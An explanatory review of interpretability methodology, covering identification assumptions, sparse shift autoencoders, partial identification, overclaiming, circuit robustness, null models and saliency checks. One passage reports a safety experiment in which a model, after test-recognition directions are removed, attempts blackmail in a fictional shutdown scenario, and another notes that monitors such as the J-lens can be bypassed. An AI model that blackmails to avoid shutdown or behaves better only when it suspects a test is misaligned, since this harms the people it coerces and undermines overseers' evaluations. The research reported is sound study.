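The assumption permits correlated concepts, as long as each sometimes changes without the other. In practice, such cases may be too rare for training to use, even though the theorem applies.

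### How well the recovery worked

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They measured MCC against known concept labels, and compared the results with those of the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders and of linear probes, which were given the labels:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
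| Language (one concept) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, changed one at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two concepts, up to both changed at once | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The first three datasets consist of single words with known differences, and the last two contain more realistic text. The method did best relative to Gemma Scope on correlated concepts, where the theorem gives the most reason to expect an advantage. However, each pair in that dataset changes at most one concept, which makes the task much easier than separating several unknown changes. On refusal, the difference from Gemma Scope was smaller than the reported variation between runs.

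The experiments also depart from the theorem. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so the language-model experiments used as many latents as activation dimensions. They replaced the count of active latents with the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise. When the number of latents exceeded the number of varying concepts, MCC fell substantially but steering became more accurate. Accurate steering is therefore not reliable evidence that the concepts have been separated.

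Even with perfect recovery, the method could not show which of the directions the model uses, any more than an ordinary sparse autoencoder can.

### Which assumptions could an experiment refute?

An assumption is testable if some observation or experiment could refute it. Economists who estimate the effect of job training from survey data usually rely on two assumptions, overlap and unconfoundedness. Overlap means that in every group of comparable workers, some could have received training and some could have gone without it. Unconfoundedness means that among comparable workers, whether a worker received training is unrelated to how that worker would have done with or without it.

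The data can provide evidence against overlap. If a large survey contains thousands of workers over 60 and none of them trained, overlap probably fails for that group. The survey can't provide similar evidence against unconfoundedness, because it never shows how a trained worker would have done without training. *Introduction to Partial Identification*, a tutorial, describes as untestable the assumption that every confounder (a common cause of training and employment) has been observed. That is true if one has only the survey, but an experiment that assigned training at random could show that the survey estimate was wrong.

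Even a perfect experiment on people leaves some assumptions untestable. Suppose half of the workers assigned to training find jobs, and so do half of those not assigned to it. The training may have affected nobody, or it may have helped half of the workers and harmed the other half. No experiment can distinguish these cases directly, because we can't observe the same worker both with and without the training.

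A researcher with a neural network can run the same input twice, once with a component active and once without it, and count exactly how many answers improve and how many get worse. She does not have to assume unconfoundedness when measuring the component's effect, because she sets the activation herself. She can also create combinations that never occur naturally, such as $A = 1$ and $B = 0$ in the two-pathway network, so a lack of overlap need not stop her either. But this does not make every assumption behind an explanation testable:

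| Assumption about a network | Can evidence refute it? |
|---|---|
| $A$ is the only route from input to output | Yes. Ablate $A$ and see whether the output survives. |
| Sentiment and topic sometimes change separately in the training pairs | Yes. Label every pair and look for separate changes. |
| The model stores all varying concepts linearly | Partly. Labelled examples can test known concepts, but not ones that nobody has thought of. |
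| Replacing an activation never wakes a dormant pathway | Partly. A researcher can look for unusual activity later in the network, but only on the inputs she tries. |
| The real concepts are the ones that change a few at a time | No. This defines which description counts as real. |

The last assumption selects formality and positivity over "formal praise" and "formal criticism". Any measurement or intervention described in one pair of terms can be translated exactly into the other. If formality and positivity often change separately, they give a sparser description, which is a good reason to prefer them for many purposes. But someone could deny that sparser concepts are more real without disputing any measurement.

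### Why passing a test is not proof

A false assumption can pass a test if it predicts the same result as the true one. In the two-pathway network, for example, ablating $B$ leaves the output unchanged, just as it would if $A$ were the only route.

Tests also cover a limited range of cases. An assumption that holds on 300 randomly chosen prompts of one kind could still fail on every prompt of another kind.

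Checking the diversity assumption for sparse shift autoencoders has a similar limit. A researcher could label the training pairs and find many in which sentiment and topic change separately. But if every change of sentiment also changed the length of the text, which she had not labelled, the "sentiment" direction could still contain length. She can still use the theorem to work out what kind of variation to look for and what will go wrong without it.

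### Reporting a range

When an assumption is doubtful, a researcher can drop it and report every answer that remains possible. This is called partial identification, and the set of possible answers is the identified set. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (2022) describes the approach as starting from plausible assumptions and working out what they imply, rather than starting from the goal of learning an exact value, as is usual.

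Suppose a researcher patches a component on 1,000 prompts to find out how often this changes the model's answer. On 100 of them, the output is too garbled to score. The answer changes on 540 of the other 900, or 60%. If the answer changes at the same rate in the garbled cases, the overall rate is also 60%. Without that assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the 100 answers changed, to 64%, if they all did. The width of this range equals the share of missing results, so testing more prompts won't narrow it if 10% of them still can't be scored.

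A sensitivity analysis weakens the assumption gradually instead of dropping it. If the rate at which the patch changes answers in the garbled cases is within 20 percentage points of the rate in the others, the garbled rate lies between 40% and 80%, and the overall rate lies between 58% and 62%. We can also start with a conclusion and work out what it requires. Theconclusion that the patch changes more than half of the answers holds whatever happened in the garbled cases. The conclusion that it changes at least 58% requires a rate of at least 40% among the garbled cases, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

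Ranges can be too wide to be useful. The job-training tutorial simulates 1,000 workers, with prior experience as an unmeasured confounder, and sets the true effect of training on employment at 27 percentage points. In *Partial Identification*, a set of slides on the same example, 63.6% of trained workers and 25.4% of untrained ones have jobs, a gap of 38.2 points. Under the simulation's settings, about 42% of the workers train. With no assumption about the missing outcomes, the effect could be anywhere from about −30 to +70 points. This kind of range is always 100 points wide and includes zero when the outcome is yes-or-no, so it can't establish whether training helps.

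In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions get stronger. He adds that richer data can ease the problem, which is encouraging for work on neural networks because researchers can often run another intervention instead of making another assumption.

When the explanation is a circuit, the identified set is a set of candidate circuits rather than an interval of numbers, and a researcher can report what all the remaining candidates have in common. With only natural inputs, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all fit the two-pathway network. Each contains $A$ or $B$, so the researcher can claim that the output depends on at least one of them, provided that the right circuit is among the candidates.

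Identification results and robustness guarantees can both rest on a proof, but they support different claims:

| | Robustness guarantee | Identification result |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds fixed | The explanation method and a set of permitted changes, such as all changes to an image within a certain distance | The evidence, the admissible explanations and the other assumptions |
| What it rules out | A permitted change that alters the explanation by more than a stated amount | Two admissible explanations that fit the evidence perfectly but belong to different equivalence classes |
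| What would refute it | A permitted change that alters the explanation by more than that amount | Two such explanations, found while all the assumptions hold. If an assumption is false, the theorem still stands but does not apply. |

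## How far do published claims go beyond their evidence?

Readers can question an identification assumption only if they know that a claim depends on it. Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks, including Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects and Makelov and colleagues' study of how patching a subspace can mislead. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them elsewhere. Five papers treated a validation metric, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so in part. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, distinguished the metric from the claim, and both were written to show how such metrics fail.

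Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and one person judged them, so they don't treat them as representative of the field. Some of their descriptions also don't match the papers. Wang and colleagues found backup heads and reported that their circuit failed the completeness test, but Lin and Liu write that the team never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, and record no test that could have counted against the circuit. They also say the study patched 10 attention heads, whereas its circuit has 26.

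Their account of Makelov and colleagues is also imprecise. They say that activating a direction perpendicular to the right one produced the same change, but the patch used a single direction that combined a part the network ignores with a part that is normally dormant. None of this affects the finding that the ten papers lack a dedicated section, but it is a reason to check the individual verdicts before repeating them.

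### Thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu then had two people judge 30 papers independently. They report how often the two agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

| Question about the paper | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| How causal is the claim in the abstract? | 80% | 0.56 |
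| Does it disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it report a test that could refute its claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric take the place of assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

A $\kappa$ of 0.26 with 57% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. On the last question, the answer was yes for 19 papers if disagreements were resolved in the paper's favour and for 26 if they were resolved against it. Lin and Liu accept that these counts depend on the coding rules. They are more confident in their finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions.

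That result is the weakest, because the two people saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. Abstracts have no sections, so the two would have counted zero even if every paper had a section on its assumptions. One of the authors repeated the exercise on 20 of the papers and again counted zero, but also used only abstracts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, yet they present the zero as a finding about the papers. The full-text evidence covers only the original ten papers.

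### From evidence to wording

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare what common methods establish with what readers may take the results to mean. These are some of the gaps they describe:

| Evidence | Possible wording | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept from the activations | "The model computes with this concept" | The concept is decodable |
| A description predicts when a feature is active | "This feature represents deception" | The description separates active from inactive contexts |
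| Ablating a circuit changes a behaviour | "This is the circuit for the behaviour" | This ablation has an effect on the tested prompts |
| Adding a direction to the activations causes more refusals | "The model has a refusal variable" | The direction can be used to control refusal in the tested conditions |
| A saliency map highlights a word | "The model generally relies on this word" | The output is sensitive to the word in this input |
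| A sparse autoencoder has a low error | "These are the model's features" | This is one of several dictionaries that fit |

The evidence in the first two rows is associations, and the evidence in the next two is interventions. In every row, the stronger claim could be true, but the experiment would give the same results if it were false.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how common such wording is. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder. The wording was on a higher rung than the method for 53.5% of the claims that could be scored (95% confidence interval: 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so the stronger wording was not just a way to save space.

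The figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. The coding instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts it on the association rung. By the checklist, concluding from a probe study that a model "encodes" tense is not overclaiming. The instructions also made no distinction between "may encode" and "encodes". When the same language model classified the claims again with a fixed prompt, the rate fell to 41.9%.

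Strong wording can also accompany strong evidence. One paper in the sample describes an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which goes beyond what its method can establish, but several groups have replicated its findings. The 53.5% is best read as a rough estimate of how often someone who takes the wording literally would conclude too much. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

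### A global workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, has internal representations that play a role similar to the shared workspace in global workspace theory. This is a much broader claim than that a circuit performs a task. According to the theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read.

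They find these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It asks how a small change to the activations in a middle layer would affect what the model says, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream in the last layer at the same or a later position, the lens uses the average derivative

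$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider". The "J-space" consists of all activations that are sums of a few such directions, usually no more than 25.

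In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the components of the model's activations along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. They also checked whether the "ant" direction might simply encode some of the answer "6". If so, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should take effect in the same layers, but the concept swap took effect in earlier layers.

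They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They built a representation of each concept without using the J-lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The first column below shows results from an experiment in which the model thinks of something, such as a sport, and names it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely words. The second column shows results from two-step questions like the one about spiders, where a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the most likely one.

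| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the representation inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space values held at normal | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space had most of the effect, although it accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. The last row reports a test for a rival route, in which the remainder affects the answer without passing through the J-space. The test found little sign of it.

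Another experiment distinguishes information that can be decoded from information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was readable from the J-lens in both tasks, so reading it would not have shown which task depended on that representation.

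These experiments support the claim that J-space contents mediate some reasoning on the tested prompts, but give weaker support to the claim that one representation can serve many different operations. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to 16 operations, such as naming a country's capital or its language, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps succeeded more often when the original concept was strongly present in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-lens may miss some of the model's working representations, or that some computations may not use a workspace at all, but the failed swaps do not distinguish between these explanations.

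The boundary of the J-space also depends on a chosen limit on how many J-lens directions can be combined. There are more of these directions than dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues note that they may span the whole residual stream, so without a limit there might be nothing outside the J-space to compare it with. They call the limit somewhat arbitrary and used 16 in one of the experiments above and 25 in the other. The method also selects directions for their average effect on the model's words, so one would expect them to affect its answers more than the remainder does. This matters less for the spider question, because a direction selected for saying "spider" need not have any effect on saying "8". Comparing J-lens directions with others that have equally large effects on the output would be a harder test of whether they are special.

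In a safety experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a fictional scenario in which it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and it often remarked that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments, such as "fake" and "simulation". Remarks about being tested fell from 71% to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). They conclude that recognising the test had helped to keep the model from misbehaving. This conclusion requires the further assumption that removing the directions did not affect the model's behaviour in another way, for example by making its reasoning worse. In their other experiments, removing J-space contents more broadly did impair reasoning.

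### What "global workspace" claims

Gurnee and colleagues state many limits on their claims. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences, and they do not claim that it has the separate specialised processes or recurrent loops that global workspace theory attributes to the brain. They also do not claim that all deceptive planning would appear in the J-space. They call a set of representations "workspace-like" if it has five properties, such as being reportable and usable in flexible reasoning. Their title is reasonable under that definition, but a neuroscientist could take "global workspace" to mean considerably more.

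Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens by discussing brain activity that people can consciously access. A reader who stops there may infer a stronger claim than the one in the paper.

Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory call the finding a landmark. But they say that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity found in the brain, and that "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, has not yet been fully demonstrated. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

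### Would a second analyst reach the same conclusion?

A single study doesn't show what would have happened with other reasonable settings. Mahale tested this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices in the circuit search, including the ablation method, the metric, the prompts and the seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

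Mahale excluded one search method that crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Only 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network it was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed), giving nine possible statements.

The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements. If $n_c$ combinations lead to statement $c$, out of $N$ in total, it is

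$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so $F$ is 0.53. With nine equally common statements, it would be about 0.89. Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. Standardising the metric had the largest effect but lowered the rate only to 59.4%, and standardising the seed barely changed it.

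The two most common statements were "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). These could both be true, although Mahale says they contradict each other. A small circuit might contain only the strongest connections, mostly in late layers, and a large one might contain the same connections along with many weaker ones in early layers. Differences in size also limit how much circuits can overlap. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections, but a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000 shares only 0.1% with it. About 18% of pairs combined these two sizes.

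Mahale therefore also compared only circuits with the same number of connections and removed size from the statement, so that it named only early, middle or late layers. The flip rate was then 27.1%. This is better evidence of real disagreement, although the rate varied widely with circuit size. On a nearly identical measure, where the overall rate was 27.5%, it was zero for circuits of 5,000 or more connections and 58% for circuits of 100.

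### Comparison with random circuits

Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones to see how much disagreement to expect from circuits that contain no information about the task. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27.1% for discovered circuits and 38.2% for random ones. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits looked more consistent than discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because random circuits of 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the network and so all led to the same statement. The search does better than chance, but the advantage is modest for a method that is supposed to locate a mechanism.

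Mahale also asked whether the circuits might be different samples of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues propose. If so, they should tend to get the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but given their accuracy, they would have agreed almost that often by chance ($\kappa = 0.015$).

However, accuracy across circuit sizes ranged from 51% to 95%. The lower figure probably comes from the smallest circuits, which would mean they did little better than guessing between two names. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 connections. Many of these passed because about half the surviving combinations used comprehensiveness, a metric that gives a circuit a high score if removing it harms the behaviour, even if the circuit can't produce the behaviour alone. A competent analyst would probably notice that such a circuit fails the task and discard it, so the flip rate is not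 the probability that two competent analysts would disagree. But poor circuits don't fully explain the disagreement, because $\kappa$ remained below 0.05 even at the sizes where the circuits were accurate.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

### Filing an explanation with a regulator

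Mahale measures disagreement because of the European Union's AI Act. As Mahale quotes it, Annex IV requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. Mahale uses the text as amended in July 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

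Mahale's results show that a provider who chose to file a circuit could change the filing's content by changing the settings. They don't show that providers can't comply, because none of the quoted provisions requires a circuit. A provider might instead describe a system's general logic through its purpose, inputs, training and decision rules.

Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if the share of reasonable settings leading to it meets a threshold of 80% to 95%. The most common statement in this study reached 41.1%. The rule would make it harder to pick a convenient explanation but would not establish that the explanation is correct. A regulator could reduce the flip rate to zero by prescribing every setting, but the resulting statement would be no more accurate.

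### Useful without being unique

Most people who use an explanation have a practical aim and may not need it to be the only correct one. Suppose a company wants to catch prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a language model that reads it. The company trains a probe on the model's activations and tests it on thousands of new messages. If the probe catches 95% of the injections with few false alarms, the company has learned what it wanted to know. Another probe might use a different direction and work just as well, but that is no reason to distrust the first, and requiring a unique explanation would delay a useful tool without improving it.

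According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge methods by their performance on well-chosen proxy tasks instead of by internal scores. Internal scores, such as reconstruction error and scores for feature descriptions, can look good even on random networks. Failure on a proxy task is easier to see, for example when a probe misses half the injections it is meant to detect.

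Joshi and colleagues reply that conclusions beyond the proxy still require identification. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone reworded the question. They attribute such failures to non-identification, since the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new data.

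This reply seems right about new conditions but too strong as a general rule. If future messages come from the same source as the test messages, ordinary sampling is enough to predict the probe's performance, whatever it detects. Identification matters once the messages change, and attackers will change them on purpose. Even then, the company could test the probe on new kinds of attack without finding out how the model recognises them, though knowing the mechanism would help the company guess which attacks to try.

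Pragmatic work also seems less prone to overclaiming. In the pilot study, an average of 35% of claims in applied papers were worded more strongly than the method supported, compared with 64% in papers on circuit discovery. Joshi and colleagues single out a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes that monitor a deployed system as an example of well-calibrated wording. The paper reports where the probes worked and where they failed to generalise, and says little about what the model represents.

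The pragmatic argument therefore protects some claims and not others:

| Practical success can support | It cannot by itself support |
|---|---|
| This probe catches most injections in messages like those tested | The model recognises injections by means of this direction |
| Adding this direction makes the model refuse more often on prompts of this kind | The direction will also stop new jailbreaks |
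| Disabling this circuit stopped the behaviour in our tests | The behaviour has no other route |
| The J-lens helps auditors find worrying transcripts | A transcript with nothing worrying in the J-lens is safe |

The last row matters most for safety. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens as a way to flag transcripts for review that takes little compute, and it can be useful for this even if it misses some. They do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, and a plan might involve a concept that has no single-word name in the vocabulary.

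## How should a study state and test the limits of its claims?

Lin and Liu want conferences to ask five things of any paper that makes a causal claim about the inside of a network:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the evidence and reasoning that should single out the answer.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
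4. For each core assumption, report a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or at least the finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a partly overlapping workflow. Researchers first specify the task by its queries, admissible explanations and error measure. They then report the best explanation's error, whether the evidence supports one explanation or an equivalence class, and how much the result varies with seeds, data and analysis choices. Finally, they compare the result with null models and state its scope. They don't have to use formal notation, as long as they could state their choices if asked.

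Each proposal has a gap that the other fills. A study could follow Lin and Liu's list without ever looking for a second circuit that works as well as the first. The workflow asks researchers to state their assumptions, but not to work out what happens to the conclusion if one of them is false. Combining the two gives this procedure:

1. State the estimand and the scope: which model, which inputs, which intervention.
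2. List the assumptions that lead from the measurement to the claim.
3. Name the rival explanations.
4. Run tests on which the claim and its rivals disagree, and compare the result with null models.
5. Say how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small was complete, and it failed the test. The last step of this procedure would also require them to state how that failure affects their main claim. They could still claim that the circuit's 26 heads are enough to recover 87% of the model's performance, but not that these are all the heads the model uses for the task.

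### Predictions that could fail

A claim has to be definite before anyone can test it. The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) takes a vague claim and improves it in stages. It starts with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function". A feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one thing, such as curves, and a DNN is a deep neural network. No experiment could refute the starting claim, because "foundation" is undefined.

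A slightly better version predicts that curve-selective neurons exist. This could turn out to be false, but finding a few such neurons would show little, since some might appear by chance or have no effect on the output. A better version predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy. The final version predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy on round objects, and that ablating the more selective neurons will lower it more. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network stores curves in directions spread over many neurons. If the rival is correct, removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

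Leavitt and Morcos seem wrong to say that the final version separates necessity from sufficiency. Both of its experiments are ablations, and they point out earlier in the paper that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient. Unlike the earlier versions, though, the final version names a rival and a result that would favour that rival.

### Null models and p-values

A null model is a system built to lack the mechanism a researcher is looking for, such as a copy of the network with random weights. The researcher runs the same analysis on many null models and checks how often they score as well as the real network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real network's score and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores of $B$ null models, the p-value is

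$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the real network, and none of 20 null models reaches 80%. The p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If 3 of 100 null models reach 80%, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.040. The second result is slightly stronger evidence, even though some null models reached 80%, because 20 null models are too few to show how rare such a score is.

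The added 1 counts the real network. If that network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would rank first out of 21 with probability 1/21. Without the added 1, the first example would give a p-value of zero, but 20 networks cannot prove that chance never produces such a score. With only 20 null models, a single one that reached 80% would raise the p-value to 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

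Researchers have to run the whole analysis, including any search, on the null models. A researcher who tries 12 layers and reports the best one should also take the best of 12 layers in each null model. If she instead tests each layer separately at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, she has about a 46% chance of at least one false positive.

### BERT's sentiment and Pythia's geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to linear probes in three experiments, each with 100 null models. One experiment trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using BERT's activations averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Even in a random network, the average reflects which words a sentence contains, and that may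 be enough to predict its sentiment.

BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the null models grew in the later layers, and each probe was trained on only 900 sentences, which may have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

In the experiment on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the null models. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and remains after they pass through random layers. The test therefore measures only what training adds.

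The remaining experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations for place names. The null models kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in every later layer. Probes on the word vectors alone had an $R^2$ (the share of variation the probe predicts) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random layers, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

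The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its word vectors. Beating this null doesn't show this, because random layers destroy some of the information in those vectors. A layer that only copied the word vectors would still score 0.45 and easily beat the null. To show that the layers add spatial information, their scores have to exceed 0.45.

### What a null model rules out

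Each null model addresses a different doubt about a result:

| Null model | What beating it counts against |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs produce the result without any training |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | Word vectors passed through random layers would do as well |
| One block of layers reset to random weights | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
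| Activations rotated at random | Any other set of axes would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | The probe or search could fit any labels at all |
| Partly trained network | The result was already there earlier in training |

A null model also has to suit the claim. Rotating the activations is a good test of a claim about individual neurons, but it cannot test the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, which works as well on rotated activations as on the originals.

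An explanation can beat a null model without being unique. In the two-pathway network, the circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ would both easily outscore networks with random connections. The tiny p-values would show that neither score is due to chance, but they would not show that each circuit leaves out half of the mechanism.

### Randomisation checks for saliency maps

Researchers have used randomised networks to test image attributions for years. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. The paper proposes two checks. One replaces a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. If a method's maps barely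 change, the maps cannot explain what the original network learned.

Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations using their gradients. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random.

For integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, fell to about zero almost immediately. For example, suppose the input is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the gradient is (3, −2, 2, −1) in the trained network and (−1, 4, −2, 1) in a random one. Multiplying by the input gives (0, 0, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −2, 1). A picture that shows only the size of each score would look the same for both,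 even though every nonzero score has changed sign.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the check's outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit is correct for a trained network, and a random network may well produce a similar map. They designed tasks for which the correct map should look different. In one, images contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object the network had to name, and the maps looked unlike those from a random network. Plain gradients did the same. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to help choose between methods.

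This is a fair objection to rejecting guided backpropagation outright. But they judged the maps by looking at examples, which Adebayo and colleagues had found to be unreliable. The original failure also matters when explaining an ordinary classifier of single objects, because a map that looks the same whatever the classifier learned is not evidence of what it learned.

### Networks with a known answer

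An attribution map can change with the weights and still be wrong. To check it, researchers need a network for which they know at least part of the correct attribution. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, made such networks from ordinary image classifiers. They used two-by-two grids of images, as Anani and colleagues did, but had the network process each image separately and gave each its own classification output. The other three images cannot affect an image's output, so any credit they receive for it is wrong. Two of the images belonged to the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

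Grad-CAM wrongly credited both images, because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Guided backpropagation and the other gradient methods were almost perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected image is exactly zero. In the randomisation checks, by contrast, Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. The two tests detect different errors, so passing one gives little assurance of passing the other.

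A method could also pass the grid test by spreading its scores evenly over the correct image. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which scores within that image are right. Success on this test also doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. When the network processed the whole grid at once, the same gradient methods, applied to the input pixels, scattered positive scores over all four images. Some of those scores may be correct, but there is no longer a known answer to compare them with.

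Researchers can build a transformer whose circuit they already know. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which connections carry out the program. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two Tracr transformers, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the fraction of a sequence that is the letter x. They also used four circuits that researchers had found in trained models: the circuit for indirect objects; the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence; the docstring circuit, which names the next variable in a description of Python code; and the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years.

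They applied three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts, and the model should outscore the circuit on the rest.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should usually matter more than adding a random path to the circuit and removing a connection from that.

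| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

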